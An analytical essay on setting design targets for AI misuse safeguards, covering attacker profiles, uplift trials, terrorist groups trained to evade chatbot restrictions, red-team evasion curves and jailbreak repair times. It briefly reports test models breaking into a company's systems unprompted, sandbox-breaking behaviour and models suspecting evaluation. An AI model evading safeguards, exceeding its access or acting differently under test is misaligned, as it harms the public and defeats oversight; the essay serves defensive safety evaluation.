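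Developers can reply that they combine identity checks, classifiers and monitoring, so each attacker should face at least one barrier they can't get past. This is good engineering, but developers then have to collect evidence for each type of attacker separately. The identity check might stop a cult that fears exposure, while only monitoring could catch a scientist with proper credentials. Evidence that the safeguards stop the cult therefore wouldn't show that they stop the scientist.

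### Borrowed methods and outside help

A scale can grade attackers by their own abilities only if they can't draw on anyone else's. Many attackers do act alone, and Hall expects AI to matter more to them than to organised groups. Secrecy also discourages sharing, because any contact might talk to the police.

The best evidence against the premise comes from Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency in northeastern Nigeria. Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy held 57 interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Their accounts, as summarised in ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*, describe an organised transfer of evasion skill:

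- From about 2023, operatives of the Islamic State (ISIS) trained one Boko Haram faction in using AI, both in person and online.
- They supplied encrypted laptops and paid subscriptions, along with advice on writing prompts and getting round the platforms' restrictions.
- Boko Haram factions set up AI teams of between five and 20 people, who passed the answers on for use in daily operations.
- When one model refused, the teams tried another.

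A fighter on such a team doesn't need to be good at evasion, because a trainer has already given him a method. On the IEC 62443 scale, he has generic skills but sophisticated means. He resembles the teenager with a published tool for attacking chlorine pumps, but he also has an instructor who can give him a new method when the old one stops working.

Even attackers who look solitary may have help. The man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025 consulted an AI chat program and died in the blast. NBC Los Angeles reports that the FBI later arrested a second man suspected of helping to supply him with chemicals, a task a chatbot can't do.

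There are reasons for caution about all of these cases. Juelich's findings are the recollections of former members, mainly about AI use in 2024, and AI companies say their safeguards have improved greatly since then. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that the group's use of AI remains conventional, although some former members said the group had once considered mass-casualty weapons. GNET, an academic network that studies how extremists use technology, finds it difficult to determine generative AI's specific effect in the attacks of 2025. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reports limited evidence that these tools significantly improve terrorists' operational capability.

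These doubts are mostly about how much harm AI adds. They don't affect the narrower finding that a terrorist organisation taught other people to evade safeguards, and a scale of attackers has to account for that.

A better reply is that borrowed methods go out of date. A fighter who had memorised the Fable 5 jailbreak would have been stuck once Anthropic blocked it. A published jailbreak is therefore less valuable than it seems on the day it appears. This reply is weaker when the advice continues, as it did for several years between ISIS and Boko Haram.

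Developers could therefore grade attackers by the best method they can obtain, not the best they could invent. Smartcard evaluators already do something similar when they assume that a second attacker has the first one's script. This grading would be less tidy than a scale of skill, because developers would need different tests for a beginner with no contacts and a beginner with an ISIS instructor, even though both have the same ability.

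### Zhang's six attributes

One alternative to a scale is a profile, which scores each attribute separately and doesn't combine the scores. Zhang's version has six attributes and 29 tiers:

| Attribute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (S) | uses existing chatbots | runs their own copy of a model | builds tools and workflows around models | changes a model's weights | extends what the field thinks possible |
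| Prior domain knowledge (P) | none | knows the concepts and can follow a protocol | some specific expertise, can plan an approach | works and solves problems independently | intuitive mastery |
| Organisational capacity (C) | one person, or a cluster of up to four | about 4 to 12 people with informal leaders | 12 to 30 people with defined roles | 30 to 100 people under central command | 100 or more, with knowledge that outlasts individual members |
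| Operational infrastructure (I) | what anyone can get | restricted or institutional access | their own purpose-built facilities | large, permanent facilities | – |
| Financial capacity (F) | under $1,000 | $1,000 to $50,000 | $50,000 to $1 million | $1 million to $10 million | over $10 million |
| Time horizon (T) | under a day | up to a week | up to a month | up to six months | longer |

Zhang took most of the tiers from existing theories. The organisational tiers, for instance, follow a typology of terrorist groups that is supported by 254 cases from a terrorism database. Only the tiers for money and time are based mainly on records of past attacks. For money, he used an analysis of 40 plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in 2026 prices. For time, he used 272 US terrorism cases. About 5% took less than a day to plan and one in five took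 no more than ten days, but some took years. Zhang treats his top financial tier as preliminary because so few cases were expensive.

The financial record supports using a profile rather than a single scale. If nearly all of these plots fall into the two lowest tiers, a scale based mainly on budgets would hardly distinguish between them and would put a practised cell in the same class as a clumsy beginner.

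A profile is a list of six scores. Zhang's own example is an imaginary radicalised graduate student in microbiology, who works alone for several months with access to a university laboratory and very little money:

[S2, P3, C1, I2, F1, T4]

Aum's biological programme can serve as a real case. Its leader's training without practice suggests P3. The cult had thousands of members, but Bleek describes a technical effort with a short attention span, so C4 seems fairer than C5, which requires lasting institutional knowledge. It built its own production facilities (I3), had more than $10 million (F5) and kept trying for years (T5). There were no AI models to use, which leaves the first score blank:

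[–, P3, C4, I3, F5, T5]

Aum was strong in everything except knowledge of the field, of which it had about as much as the imaginary student. For the chemical programme, the P score would rise to about 4 and the other scores would stay the same. IEC 62443 would have to give both programmes the same level, which would be wrong for one of them.

Separate scores also lead to different tests for attackers whom a single label, such as "moderately capable actors", would group together. Zhang argues that the student already has the relevant knowledge and would mostly want help with planning and logistics, so testers should recruit people with doctoral training and give them planning tasks. His second example is a group of five criminals who attack computer systems for money, scored [S3, P2, C2, I3, F3, T2]. They have better tools and more money than the student but know less about their target and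 have less time. He suggests testing whether the model fills gaps in their knowledge over several connected sessions.

This accuracy has costs. Five attributes with five tiers and one with four give

5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 4 = 12,500

possible profiles, and no developer can test against them all. Nor do they form a ranking. The student has more knowledge and time than the criminals, who have more of everything else, so neither profile is stronger. A developer can't say that its safeguards hold "up to" a profile as it could with a level. Any ranking in which each class has at least as much of everything as the class below can include no more than 24 of the 12,500 profiles.

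Scoring is also open to dispute. Zhang rates the student S2, which means running their own copy of a model, but describes the student as having minimal experience beyond ordinary consumer chatbots, which sounds like S1. Even a one-tier difference could matter, because Zhang wants developers to commit to a profile before testing, and the tier determines how hard the testers should try.

The six scores leave out motivation. Zhang describes the student as ideologically committed, but a student who was merely curious would get the same scores. The time horizon captures some of the difference, because committed people keep going for longer. It doesn't capture fear of arrest, which mattered for Aum but not for the attackers who killed themselves. Leaving motivation out does spare testers from scoring something they can't measure, which is also why the Common Criteria give it no points.

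Evasion skill is the most important attribute missing from Zhang's taxonomy for grading misuse safeguards. Zhang wrote the taxonomy mainly for developers of open-weight models, whose users can remove the safeguards, so its technical tiers grade engineering. A person who spends seven hours inventing a new jailbreak for a public chatbot could score S1 because they are still using an existing interface, while someone who follows a tutorial to run a small model on a laptop scores S2. Developers of hosted models would need a seventh attribute for evasion skill, which should include any methods the attacker can borrow.

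A developer can recover much of the lost simplicity by choosing a few profiles carefully. If one profile has at least as much of every attribute as another, a test against the stronger one also covers the weaker one. The developer can then drop every profile that another one covers and test against the rest, perhaps four or five, each with a short name. Zhang also allows ranges such as T1 to T3, so one profile can describe a whole group of attackers.

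This works only if the tiers are in the right order, and the infrastructure tiers may not be. A cult with its own laboratory scores I3 and a student with access to a university laboratory scores I2, so a developer might drop the student from the list. But the student, unlike the cult, has a university email address and would probably pass an identity check.

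## How much AI help changes what novices, specialists and states can do

IEC 62443 orders its security levels from the weakest attacker to the strongest, but the uplift from AI need not follow that order. A state with its own weapons programme may learn nothing from a chatbot, while a beginner may learn a great deal and still be unable to make a weapon.

### Ladders and gates

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an essay from the think tank CSIS, compares a harmful outcome, such as a finished nuclear weapon, to a gate, and an actor's means of achieving it to a ladder. The outcome becomes feasible for an actor whose ladder reaches the gate. The gate's height represents how hard the outcome is to achieve, not how bad it would be. Few actors start at the bottom, because most already have some rungs, such as expertise, money, materials or staff. A model adds rungs by supplying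 information, plans, code or troubleshooting advice.

A little notation makes the picture more exact. Let *G* be the height of the gate, *h* the height an actor reaches unaided and *a* the height the model adds. The model decides whether the actor gets through only if

*h* < *G* ≤ *h* + *a*

Suppose an attacker needs a capability score of 10 to succeed. With AI help, a novice rises from 2 to 6 and still fails, while a specialist rises from 8 to 10 and succeeds. A state that starts at 12 could already succeed without help. The AI changes the outcome only for the specialist, even though the novice gains twice as much.

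Describing an attacker's capability as a single level is a simplification, because one resource can't always replace another. A model may explain uranium enrichment, but it cannot supply the centrifuges. Actors who can already carry out an attack can also gain speed, scale or concealment from a model, which CSIS counts as dangerous too. CSIS therefore wants US agencies to develop tests that compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model. Most of the large trials so far have included novices.

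### Novices in the laboratory

The best evidence on physical work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence.

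The trial randomly assigned 77 participants to use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial came close to measuring the help that safeguards are supposed to withhold.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks. A difference of one person is no evidence that the models hindered anyone, and the trial was too small to show that they were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

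The researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI help makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could be anything from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling, though the estimated probability of some benefit was about 85%. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and it succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

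Those partial gains matter because an attacker with two years instead of eight weeks might turn faster progress into success. But an attacker starting at home would have to equip a laboratory, obtain the materials and join the tasks into one project, none of which the participants had to do.

An earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), made the same comparison with complete beginners but had too few participants for conclusive results.

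### Why written plans improve more than laboratory work

Novices gain much more on written and computer-based tasks. AISI found that non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds (interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet. *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks*, a 2026 paper from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it on eight sets of biology problems that people can solve at a computer. Novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets where the two could be compared.

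The AISI figure is a ratio of odds, so it does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded with AI. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, their odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 1.175, which corresponds to 54% of the AI group succeeding, or 2.7 times the share. If half of the internet group had succeeded, the same ratio would give 82% for the AI group, only 1.6 times the share.

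Part of the gap between written and laboratory results therefore comes from how they are calculated, but most of it is probably real. Laboratory work requires trained hands and eyes as well as a correct plan. Participants in both of Hong's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because a technique is easier to copy after watching it.

Novices also find it hard to notice when a model is wrong. In one of the five tasks, the models often recommended the wrong materials, a mistake a specialist might have spotted. The AI group placed its first orders sooner than the internet group, but its orders were correct about as often. Novices don't get all the help a model could give, either. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, and on the computer-based problems the models did better alone than with a novice directing them.

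Help at only one stage adds less to the chance of finishing when a project is long. Suppose a novice has an 80% chance of succeeding at each of ten steps. The chance of completing all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A model that guarantees success at the planning step raises this only to 0.8⁹, about 13%, while one that lifts every step to 85% raises it to 0.85¹⁰, about 20%. Advice during the work, when a culture dies or an instrument gives an odd reading, could therefore matter more than a perfect plan.

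Models have improved at giving troubleshooting advice, and by the end of 2025 every leading model that AISI tested outperformed human experts on written troubleshooting questions. In AISI's internal studies, novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and those who used the model more did better. Hong and colleagues found no such link between heavy use and success at growing cells. The link in AISI's studies may only reflect persistence, since determined people ask more questions and try more often.

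Some researchers think the laboratory barrier is lower than the trial suggests. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), cites an analysis arguing that others overstate the need for hands-on skill, and that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a dangerous virus. This does not refute the trial, because a novice with accurate guidance may still fail. But the trial tested models that are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case.

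### Deciding when uplift is material

An estimate such as 1.42 does not tell a developer whether to worry. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, propose fixing the answer before the test begins. They work at Amazon and at Nemesys Insights, which specialises in threats of this kind, and CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their framework has three parts:

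- It defines who may take part. For biology, participants must have passed at least one relevant college course but must not have completed a degree in the subject.
- It defines the attack. Participants plan each stage of one intended to cause at least 100 casualties. In the study, they imagined a lone attacker with $7,500, or for nuclear material a smuggler with $75,000.
- It defines material uplift by comparing their plans with those of people who had only public tools.

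The comparison uses three groups. The first writes a plan without the model on day one and revises it with the model on day two. The second plans without the model throughout, and the third has the model from the start. This design separates the model's help in writing a plan from its help in improving one. Experts score the plans for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success without knowing which ones had AI help.

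Uplift is material if at least one of these scores rises in both comparisons by at least a tenth of the scale, which is ten percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100%. Both rises must also be statistically significant after a correction for testing many scores at once.

Gupta and colleagues applied the framework to an unreleased model, using 527 participants and 67 experts. The model crossed the threshold only for radiological weapons. In chemistry, the experts judged that 69% of the AI-assisted plans they assessed had instruction at expert level or above, yet the AI-assisted plans were not materially better than those of people with a search engine. Expert-sounding answers are therefore a poor sign of uplift. Amazon then strengthened the model's training and filters against radiological misuse, and the model was below the threshold in a repeat test.

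Fixing the rule beforehand stops a developer from changing it after an awkward result, but this rule is strict about what counts as uplift. A model that raised the estimated chance of mass casualties from 1% to 9% would increase it ninefold and still miss the ten-point threshold. Another score might show the uplift, since any one score is enough. Requiring both comparisons to agree could also hide real help. In at least one domain, they moved significantly in opposite directions, so a model can be good at starting plans but bad at improving them.

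The framework also covers only one class of attacker, people with minimal training. Gupta and colleagues left out complete beginners and anyone of medium or high skill, so their finding of no material uplift in biology does not carry over to a microbiologist.

Small trials provide even weaker evidence. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which 20 novices without a science background planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Reflection compared its own model, Beam, with the open-weight model Kimi K3 and concluded that neither gives novices material help, but acknowledged that the sample was small and that one outlier had a large influence. A trial this small could easily miss a real effect.

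### Specialists and organised groups

Specialists ask better questions than novices and can recognise bad answers, which suggests they gain more from AI help, but they also have less to learn. Chan and colleagues expect the balance to vary with training. People with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, and experts from neighbouring fields may use a model to fill gaps. Experts in the field itself mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting.

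Early tests found small gains. In 2024, OpenAI ran a trial with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, giving GPT-4 to half of each group. On a ten-point accuracy scale, the biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. Neither increase was statistically significant.

Later models have done better. Anthropic reported that in a 2025 test of Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with doctorates scored 1.97 times as high on a virus reconstruction task with the model as with the internet alone. In its 2026 trials for Claude Mythos Preview, experts with a model averaged 64% of the available marks, and those without one averaged 37%. The difference was statistically significant, but the assessors considered none of the plans fully viable.

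These trials tested only written plans, so they can't show whether experts lose as much of the benefit in the laboratory as novices do. Experts may lose less, because they already have the manual skill that novices lack. CRISPR-GPT, an AI system that plans gene-editing experiments, has already helped junior researchers carry them out successfully.

Some new abilities are available only to specialists for now. In 2026, researchers used AI models to design whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They built and tested nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. The project needed expert staff, specially adapted models and extensive laboratory screening, so CSIS thinks such work would be of little help to a malicious novice and more help to a well-equipped laboratory or a capable insider.

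Organised groups differ from individuals mainly in what they can do with an answer. According to Chan and colleagues, groups can put information to use by pooling skills and equipment, while a lone actor is limited to what one person can do. I know of no trial that has tested an organised group on physical work, so these are reasoned expectations.

Cyberattacks follow a different pattern because the attacker can do all the work on a computer. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* compared novices and technically trained people on hacking challenges. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and trained participants 1.4 times as fast. Neither figure was statistically significant, and both exclude everyone who gave up, so they could miss help that kept weaker participants going.

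Safeguards also affected the result. The model refused some questions from half of the participants who had AI, and 40% of those participants had to ask at least three more times. An uplift trial with safeguards on measures the combined effect of the model and its safeguards. A developer needs a trial with safeguards off to learn how much uplift they must prevent.

In cybersecurity, a model can also do most of the attack itself. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. An attacker who can direct such a model needs much less skill, so the starting height *h* matters less and the difference between novices and specialists begins to shrink.

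### Relative and absolute gain for states

Chan and colleagues argue that states and similarly resourced groups may gain less in relative terms, because they can already do so much. A modest improvement could nevertheless matter more in absolute terms when they combine it with specialist staff, private data and advanced facilities. An example with invented numbers shows how the two measures can rank attackers in opposite orders:

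| Actor | Chance of success without AI | Chance with AI | Relative gain | Absolute gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5 times | 0.4 points |
| Organised group with a specialist | 5% | 10% | 2 times | 5 points |
| State programme | 50% | 60% | 1.2 times | 10 points |

An estimate of who is the greater danger also has to include how many people would try and how much harm each could do, which neither column shows and uplift trials don't measure. If a thousand such novices and ten such states made an attempt, the model would add about four successes among the novices and one among the states. The state's weapon would probably be far more destructive, but a state also has territory and a government that others can threaten in return.

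Uplift trials can't measure how much AI helps a state, because no developer can recruit a weapons programme as a test group. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic instead imitated a capable user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model lists uplift trials, attempts by outside experts to draw out dangerous help, and tests with a US government centre. The company also tested versions without safeguards and combined the best scores from any version.

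Anthropic still could not rule out that its model would help moderately resourced state programmes. Zhang reports that the tests were no longer hard enough to exclude such help, which is different from finding it, and that the company warned a clear exclusion might soon become difficult or impossible. Zhang also quotes the computer scientist David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show a system to be dangerous but cannot show it to be safe. "Not ruled out" is therefore an uncomfortable basis for a developer's decision, since it could remain true of every later model.

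AI may help moderately capable states most, because a leading nuclear power has already overcome most of the barriers and a poor state may lack the factories that no model can provide. CSIS cites Allison and Herzog (2025), who argue that AI could lower the barriers for states that already have scientists, industry or a civilian nuclear programme, and might make secret work harder to detect. Libya's nuclear programme was short of the kind of expertise a model might offer, but it also lacked much else. International inspectors are exploring AI too, for example to analyse satellite images, so it could also help expose a secret programme.

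### What each class could use instead

A safeguard can only withhold help that the attacker can't get elsewhere. The alternatives differ by class:

| Class | What a model mainly adds | What it could use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | explanations, planning, advice when something fails | websites, videos, a less capable open-weight model |
| Specialist | speed, cover for gaps in neighbouring fields | colleagues, journals, an open-weight model adapted to the task |
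| Organised group | knowledge that its members can put to work | recruits, outside trainers, models on its own computers |
| State | speed, stand-ins for scarce experts | its own scientists, its own models or stolen ones |

Open-weight models appear for three of the four classes, and a state can use them too. Users can remove these models' safeguards, so it matters how far the models lag behind closed ones. In December 2025, AISI estimated the lag at four to eight months. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated six months to a year. In biology, the gap has sometimes been much smaller. According to Zhang, when OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3, the company's leading closed model, on questions about hands-on biology knowledge.

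The novices in Hong's trial used the best closed models of summer 2025. If open-weight models also trail closed ones by four to eight months in laboratory advice, they have offered similar help since some time between late 2025 and spring 2026. In that case, companies' safeguards can now withhold only the additional help that newer closed models provide.

A safeguarded chatbot's refusal could delay a novice longer than a specialist, because a novice may struggle to find, run and adapt an open-weight model. The difference shrinks once somebody offers a modified model through an ordinary website.

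Open-weight models also complicate the choice of baseline for an uplift trial. Reflection compared Beam with Kimi K3, which is a reasonable way to test whether releasing Beam adds danger when Kimi K3 is already available. But suppose five successive models each make novices 1.1 times as likely to succeed as the model before. Each release looks harmless next to its predecessor, but together they make novices 1.1⁵, or about 1.6, times as likely to succeed. Only a trial with an internet-only group would measure the total gain.

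The inequality from the ladder picture can include these alternatives. If an open-weight model adds *a*ₒ and the best closed model adds *a*, a safeguard on the closed model can keep an actor from the gate only if

*h* + *a*ₒ < *G* ≤ *h* + *a*

In the earlier example, the specialist starts at 8, the closed model adds 2 and the gate is at 10. As long as open-weight models add only 1, the safeguard stops the specialist at 9. Once open-weight models also add 2, the specialist passes the gate without attempting a jailbreak.

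## Writing a design target for AI misuse safeguards

Because other companies' releases keep changing what help a safeguard can still withhold, a developer writing a design target should begin with the help and then turn to the attacker. A usable target has seven parts:

- The help withheld, meaning the answers or actions that the safeguards should keep from the attacker.
- The attacker class, with separate entries for evasion skill and weapons skill.
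- The effort the safeguards should withstand, in hours and money.
- The access the attacker starts with, such as one anonymous account or a genuine university login.
- The methods the attacker can borrow, such as published jailbreaks or advice from an instructor.
- The test that would refute the claim.
- The time the developer allows itself for repairs after somebody breaks the safeguards.

A safeguard claim that doesn't account for borrowed methods may hold for beginners who have to invent their own jailbreaks but fail for those who copy one from a forum.

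The help withheld can be fairly specific. Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into four categories, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as debugging. The two in between are high-risk and low-risk dual use, meaning work that helps both attackers and defenders. Anthropic intends to block high-risk dual use, such as writing exploits, until it can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. It expects to allow many low-risk dual-use requests but still blocks a large fraction of them. A search for software flaws can fall into either dual-use category, depending on whether other widely available models could find the same flaws, so the boundary can shift when a competitor releases a better model.

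### What the two older standards contribute

The three kinds of level in IEC 62443 keep a developer's intention separate from its evidence:

| Level | Equivalent for an AI service |
|---|---|
| SL-T (target) | the attacker and effort that the developer chose before building |
| SL-C (capability) | what the safeguards withstood in tests with every layer switched on |
| SL-A (achieved) | what they withstand in the live service, for a particular kind of account |

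The last two can differ, for instance when testers receive a misconfigured version, as AISI did with GPT-5.5. Under IEC 62443, each zone of a plant also has its own target. An AI developer could likewise set a target for each kind of harm and each group of customers, since safeguards on the same model can be much stronger in biology than in chemistry.

The Common Criteria contribute the security target, whose written assumptions show readers which attacks the evaluation left out. If a chatbot's security target listed the assumption that every attacker has a single account, readers would know that evaluators hadn't tested the safeguards against a group with fifty accounts. A protection profile shared by several suppliers would stop each developer from picking assumptions that suit its own product. The Common Criteria's points table for attack potential is less useful until someone recalibrates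 it for AI.

### AISI's five steps

The AI Security Institute recommends a process that covers most of these parts:

1. The developer states the requirements its safeguards must satisfy, ideally with the threat actors and assumptions.
2. It lists the safeguards it plans to use.
3. It documents evidence that they are sufficient, such as red-team results, tests on existing sets of requests or automated attacks.
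4. It plans regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks can weaken safeguards that were adequate at release.
5. It decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to do so.

For the third step, AISI wants outsiders to gather evidence or check the developer's own evidence, which depends on the developer's cooperation. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes the first time Anthropic left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations. AISI was among the outside testers of the next version, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026). A developer that relies on outside tests should therefore commit to them in its design target, so that readers notice when one is missing.

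The five steps don't specify how much evidence is enough. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the UK AI Security Institute asks which measurements of a safeguard a developer should use, and what values those measurements must reach for a given level of risk.

### A safety case for one class of attacker

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows one way to write a design target. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. In the paper's example, a hypothetical developer wants to show that its AI assistant adds no more than a chosen amount of expected harm.

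The attacker is a novice, defined as an individual with little or no relevant experience and a budget under $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The budget limit is generous, since RAND assumes a lone professional hacker has at most $10,000. The case also requires experts to judge that the assistant can raise the risk only by helping novices along one path to harm. A developer that suspected its model also helped specialists could not use the argument as it stands.

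The evaluation starts with a set of harmful requests that experts consider representative of that path. Red teamers try to get the model to answer them, in any order and wording, using whatever a novice could find or buy. A grader scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the model's answer without safeguards). Each tester's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent evading the safeguards.

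The developer tests account bans separately. It tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds time to their score. If it closed their accounts, they would spend less time looking for jailbreaks and the results would vary more. A second team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust for illegal methods that testers can't use.

The novice definition doesn't mention evasion skill. Clymer and colleagues therefore recruit red teamers who are skilled at evading safeguards, so their curves should overstate what a novice could do. They also propose bonuses for successful attacks and advise against giving testers shares in the company, because the shares might rise in value if the model is released.

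### From evasion time to expected harm

The uplift model converts the curves into expected harm. The risk in a year is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts, *D* is the expected damage from a successful one, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for a person who invests time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how much time people are willing to invest. The developer calculates *R* with the safeguarded model and again with no model at all. The difference is the uplift.

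Write *p*₀ for the chance of success with no model, *p*₁ for the chance with an unguarded model and *p*₂ for the chance with a safeguarded one. (In print, the formula for the no-model case contains *p*₁, apparently by mistake.) If an unguarded user makes *Q* requests a day, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. Safeguards add the evasion time *E*(*r*), which comes from the red team's curves, so

*p*₂(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*₁(*r*/*Q*)

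The safeguarded user gets just as far as the unguarded one but takes longer, and some people give up before then.

The numbers in this example are invented. A user without safeguards makes one request a day, and safeguards add two days of evasion to each request. With safeguards, someone who spends 90 days therefore gets 30 answers, as many as a user without them gets in 30 days, and has the same chance of success.

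| Time invested | Share of attempts | Chance with no model | With an unguarded model | With a safeguarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 90 days | 30% | 0.5% | 3% | 1% |
| 180 days | 10% | 1% | 6% | 2% |
| Weighted average | | 0.31% | 2.1% | 0.56% |

The safeguarded model adds 0.25 percentage points to the average chance of success, compared with 1.79 for the unguarded one. If a success kills 1,000 people and novices make ten attempts a year, the expected harm from releasing the safeguarded model is

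10 × 0.0025 × 1,000 = 25 deaths a year

If the developer's threshold is 50, the model passes. With forty attempts a year, the figure is 100 and the model fails, although the attacker class and the strength of the safeguards haven't changed. To pass, the developer would have to halve the uplift per attempt, to 0.125 points.

Now add two specialists a year, whose chance of success the model raises from 10% to 11.5%:

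2 × 0.015 × 1,000 = 30 deaths a year

The specialists alone are below the threshold, and so are the ten novices, but together they account for 55 deaths, which exceeds it. A developer that checks each class separately against the same threshold can miss this combined total, so the target should include an estimate of how many people in each class would attempt misuse.

That estimate is probably the weakest number in the calculation, because few people have ever tried to make such weapons. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They list six assumptions, including that attempts are independent, that AI affects risk only by saving time, and that novices make the same requests in the same order whether or not the safeguards are on. They say some of the assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose each one so that errors overstate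 the risk.

With very strong safeguards, the formula seems to underestimate risk. It can give a novice a lower chance of success than with no model, as if the novice had to keep using the chatbot. A novice who finds the safeguards too slow can stop using the chatbot, so the developer should never use a *p*₂ below *p*₀.

The case also requires the model to behave the same way in the evaluation as in the live service. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues could argue that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably. This requirement now needs stronger evidence, because Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. A model that suspects a test may not behave better because of it, but a red team would want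 to rule that out.

### One month to repair

Clymer and colleagues assume that the developer needs at most a month to notice rising risk and reduce it by improving the safeguards or restricting access. To check whether a month is short enough, they simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. The harm rises gradually because novices need time to turn answers into a weapon. In the paper's example, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold.

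They acknowledge that the month is arbitrary, and the three months also depend on example parameters. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try. A widely publicised jailbreak might attract more, and in the invented example four times as many attempts were enough to break the threshold with the safeguards intact. Someone who collected all the answers they needed in the first week can also carry on after the jailbreak is fixed.

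A month is far too long for harms that need only a few answers from the model, as Clymer and colleagues point out. An attacker with a working exploit could use it the same day. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe cyber jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity. It also plans to have a team watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

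### Three draft targets

The table gives draft targets for biological and chemical weapons. The figures are illustrative and would need evidence behind them.

| Part | Novices | Skilled individuals | State programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help withheld | instructions and troubleshooting for known weapons | professional advice that fills gaps in a specialist's knowledge | work that replaces scarce experts on novel weapons |
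| Attacker class | one person with little training in either skill | a scientist who has never tried a jailbreak, or a practised jailbreaker | a large team with experts of both kinds |
| Effort | $30,000 and six months | $50,000 and a year | 5,000 hours of testing, with no claim beyond that |
| Access | ordinary accounts | a genuine post at a laboratory | approved users whom the state recruits or plants |
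| Borrowed methods | anything published or on sale within the budget | the same, plus a private tip from a colleague | anything anyone knows |
| Test | at least two days of evasion per answer, averaged over 60 requests | no universal jailbreak in 200 expert hours, and no approval for false applicants | no universal jailbreak by government specialists, and a drill that shuts off access |
| Repair | a day to block a known method, a month to meet the target again | an hour to suspend an account, a month to meet the target again | an hour to close access for everyone |

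For novices, the developer would combine refusal training, classifiers, identity checks and bans. The evidence would be the evasion curves and a continuing search of forums and black markets for new methods. Two days per answer is a demanding standard, because AISI's experts needed only seven hours against a well-protected model, or seven minutes per answer when spread over 60 requests.

The developer has to make up the difference by repairing its safeguards quickly. Clymer and colleagues assume that it retrains them on known jailbreaks every 24 hours, so each jailbreak yields only a few answers. In the evaluation, it also retrains them after every three requests a tester gets answered. Clymer and colleagues propose a bounty for new jailbreaks and suggest that the developer buy them on black markets once they are cheap enough for a novice. All this depends on the developer noticing the jailbreak,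 and one that also fools the classifiers may go unrecorded.

Even with good results, the developer could claim only that its own model is unlikely to give novices much help in making a weapon. It could not claim that novices are unable to make one with AI help, since a novice might still use an open-weight model or have a friend who is a biologist.

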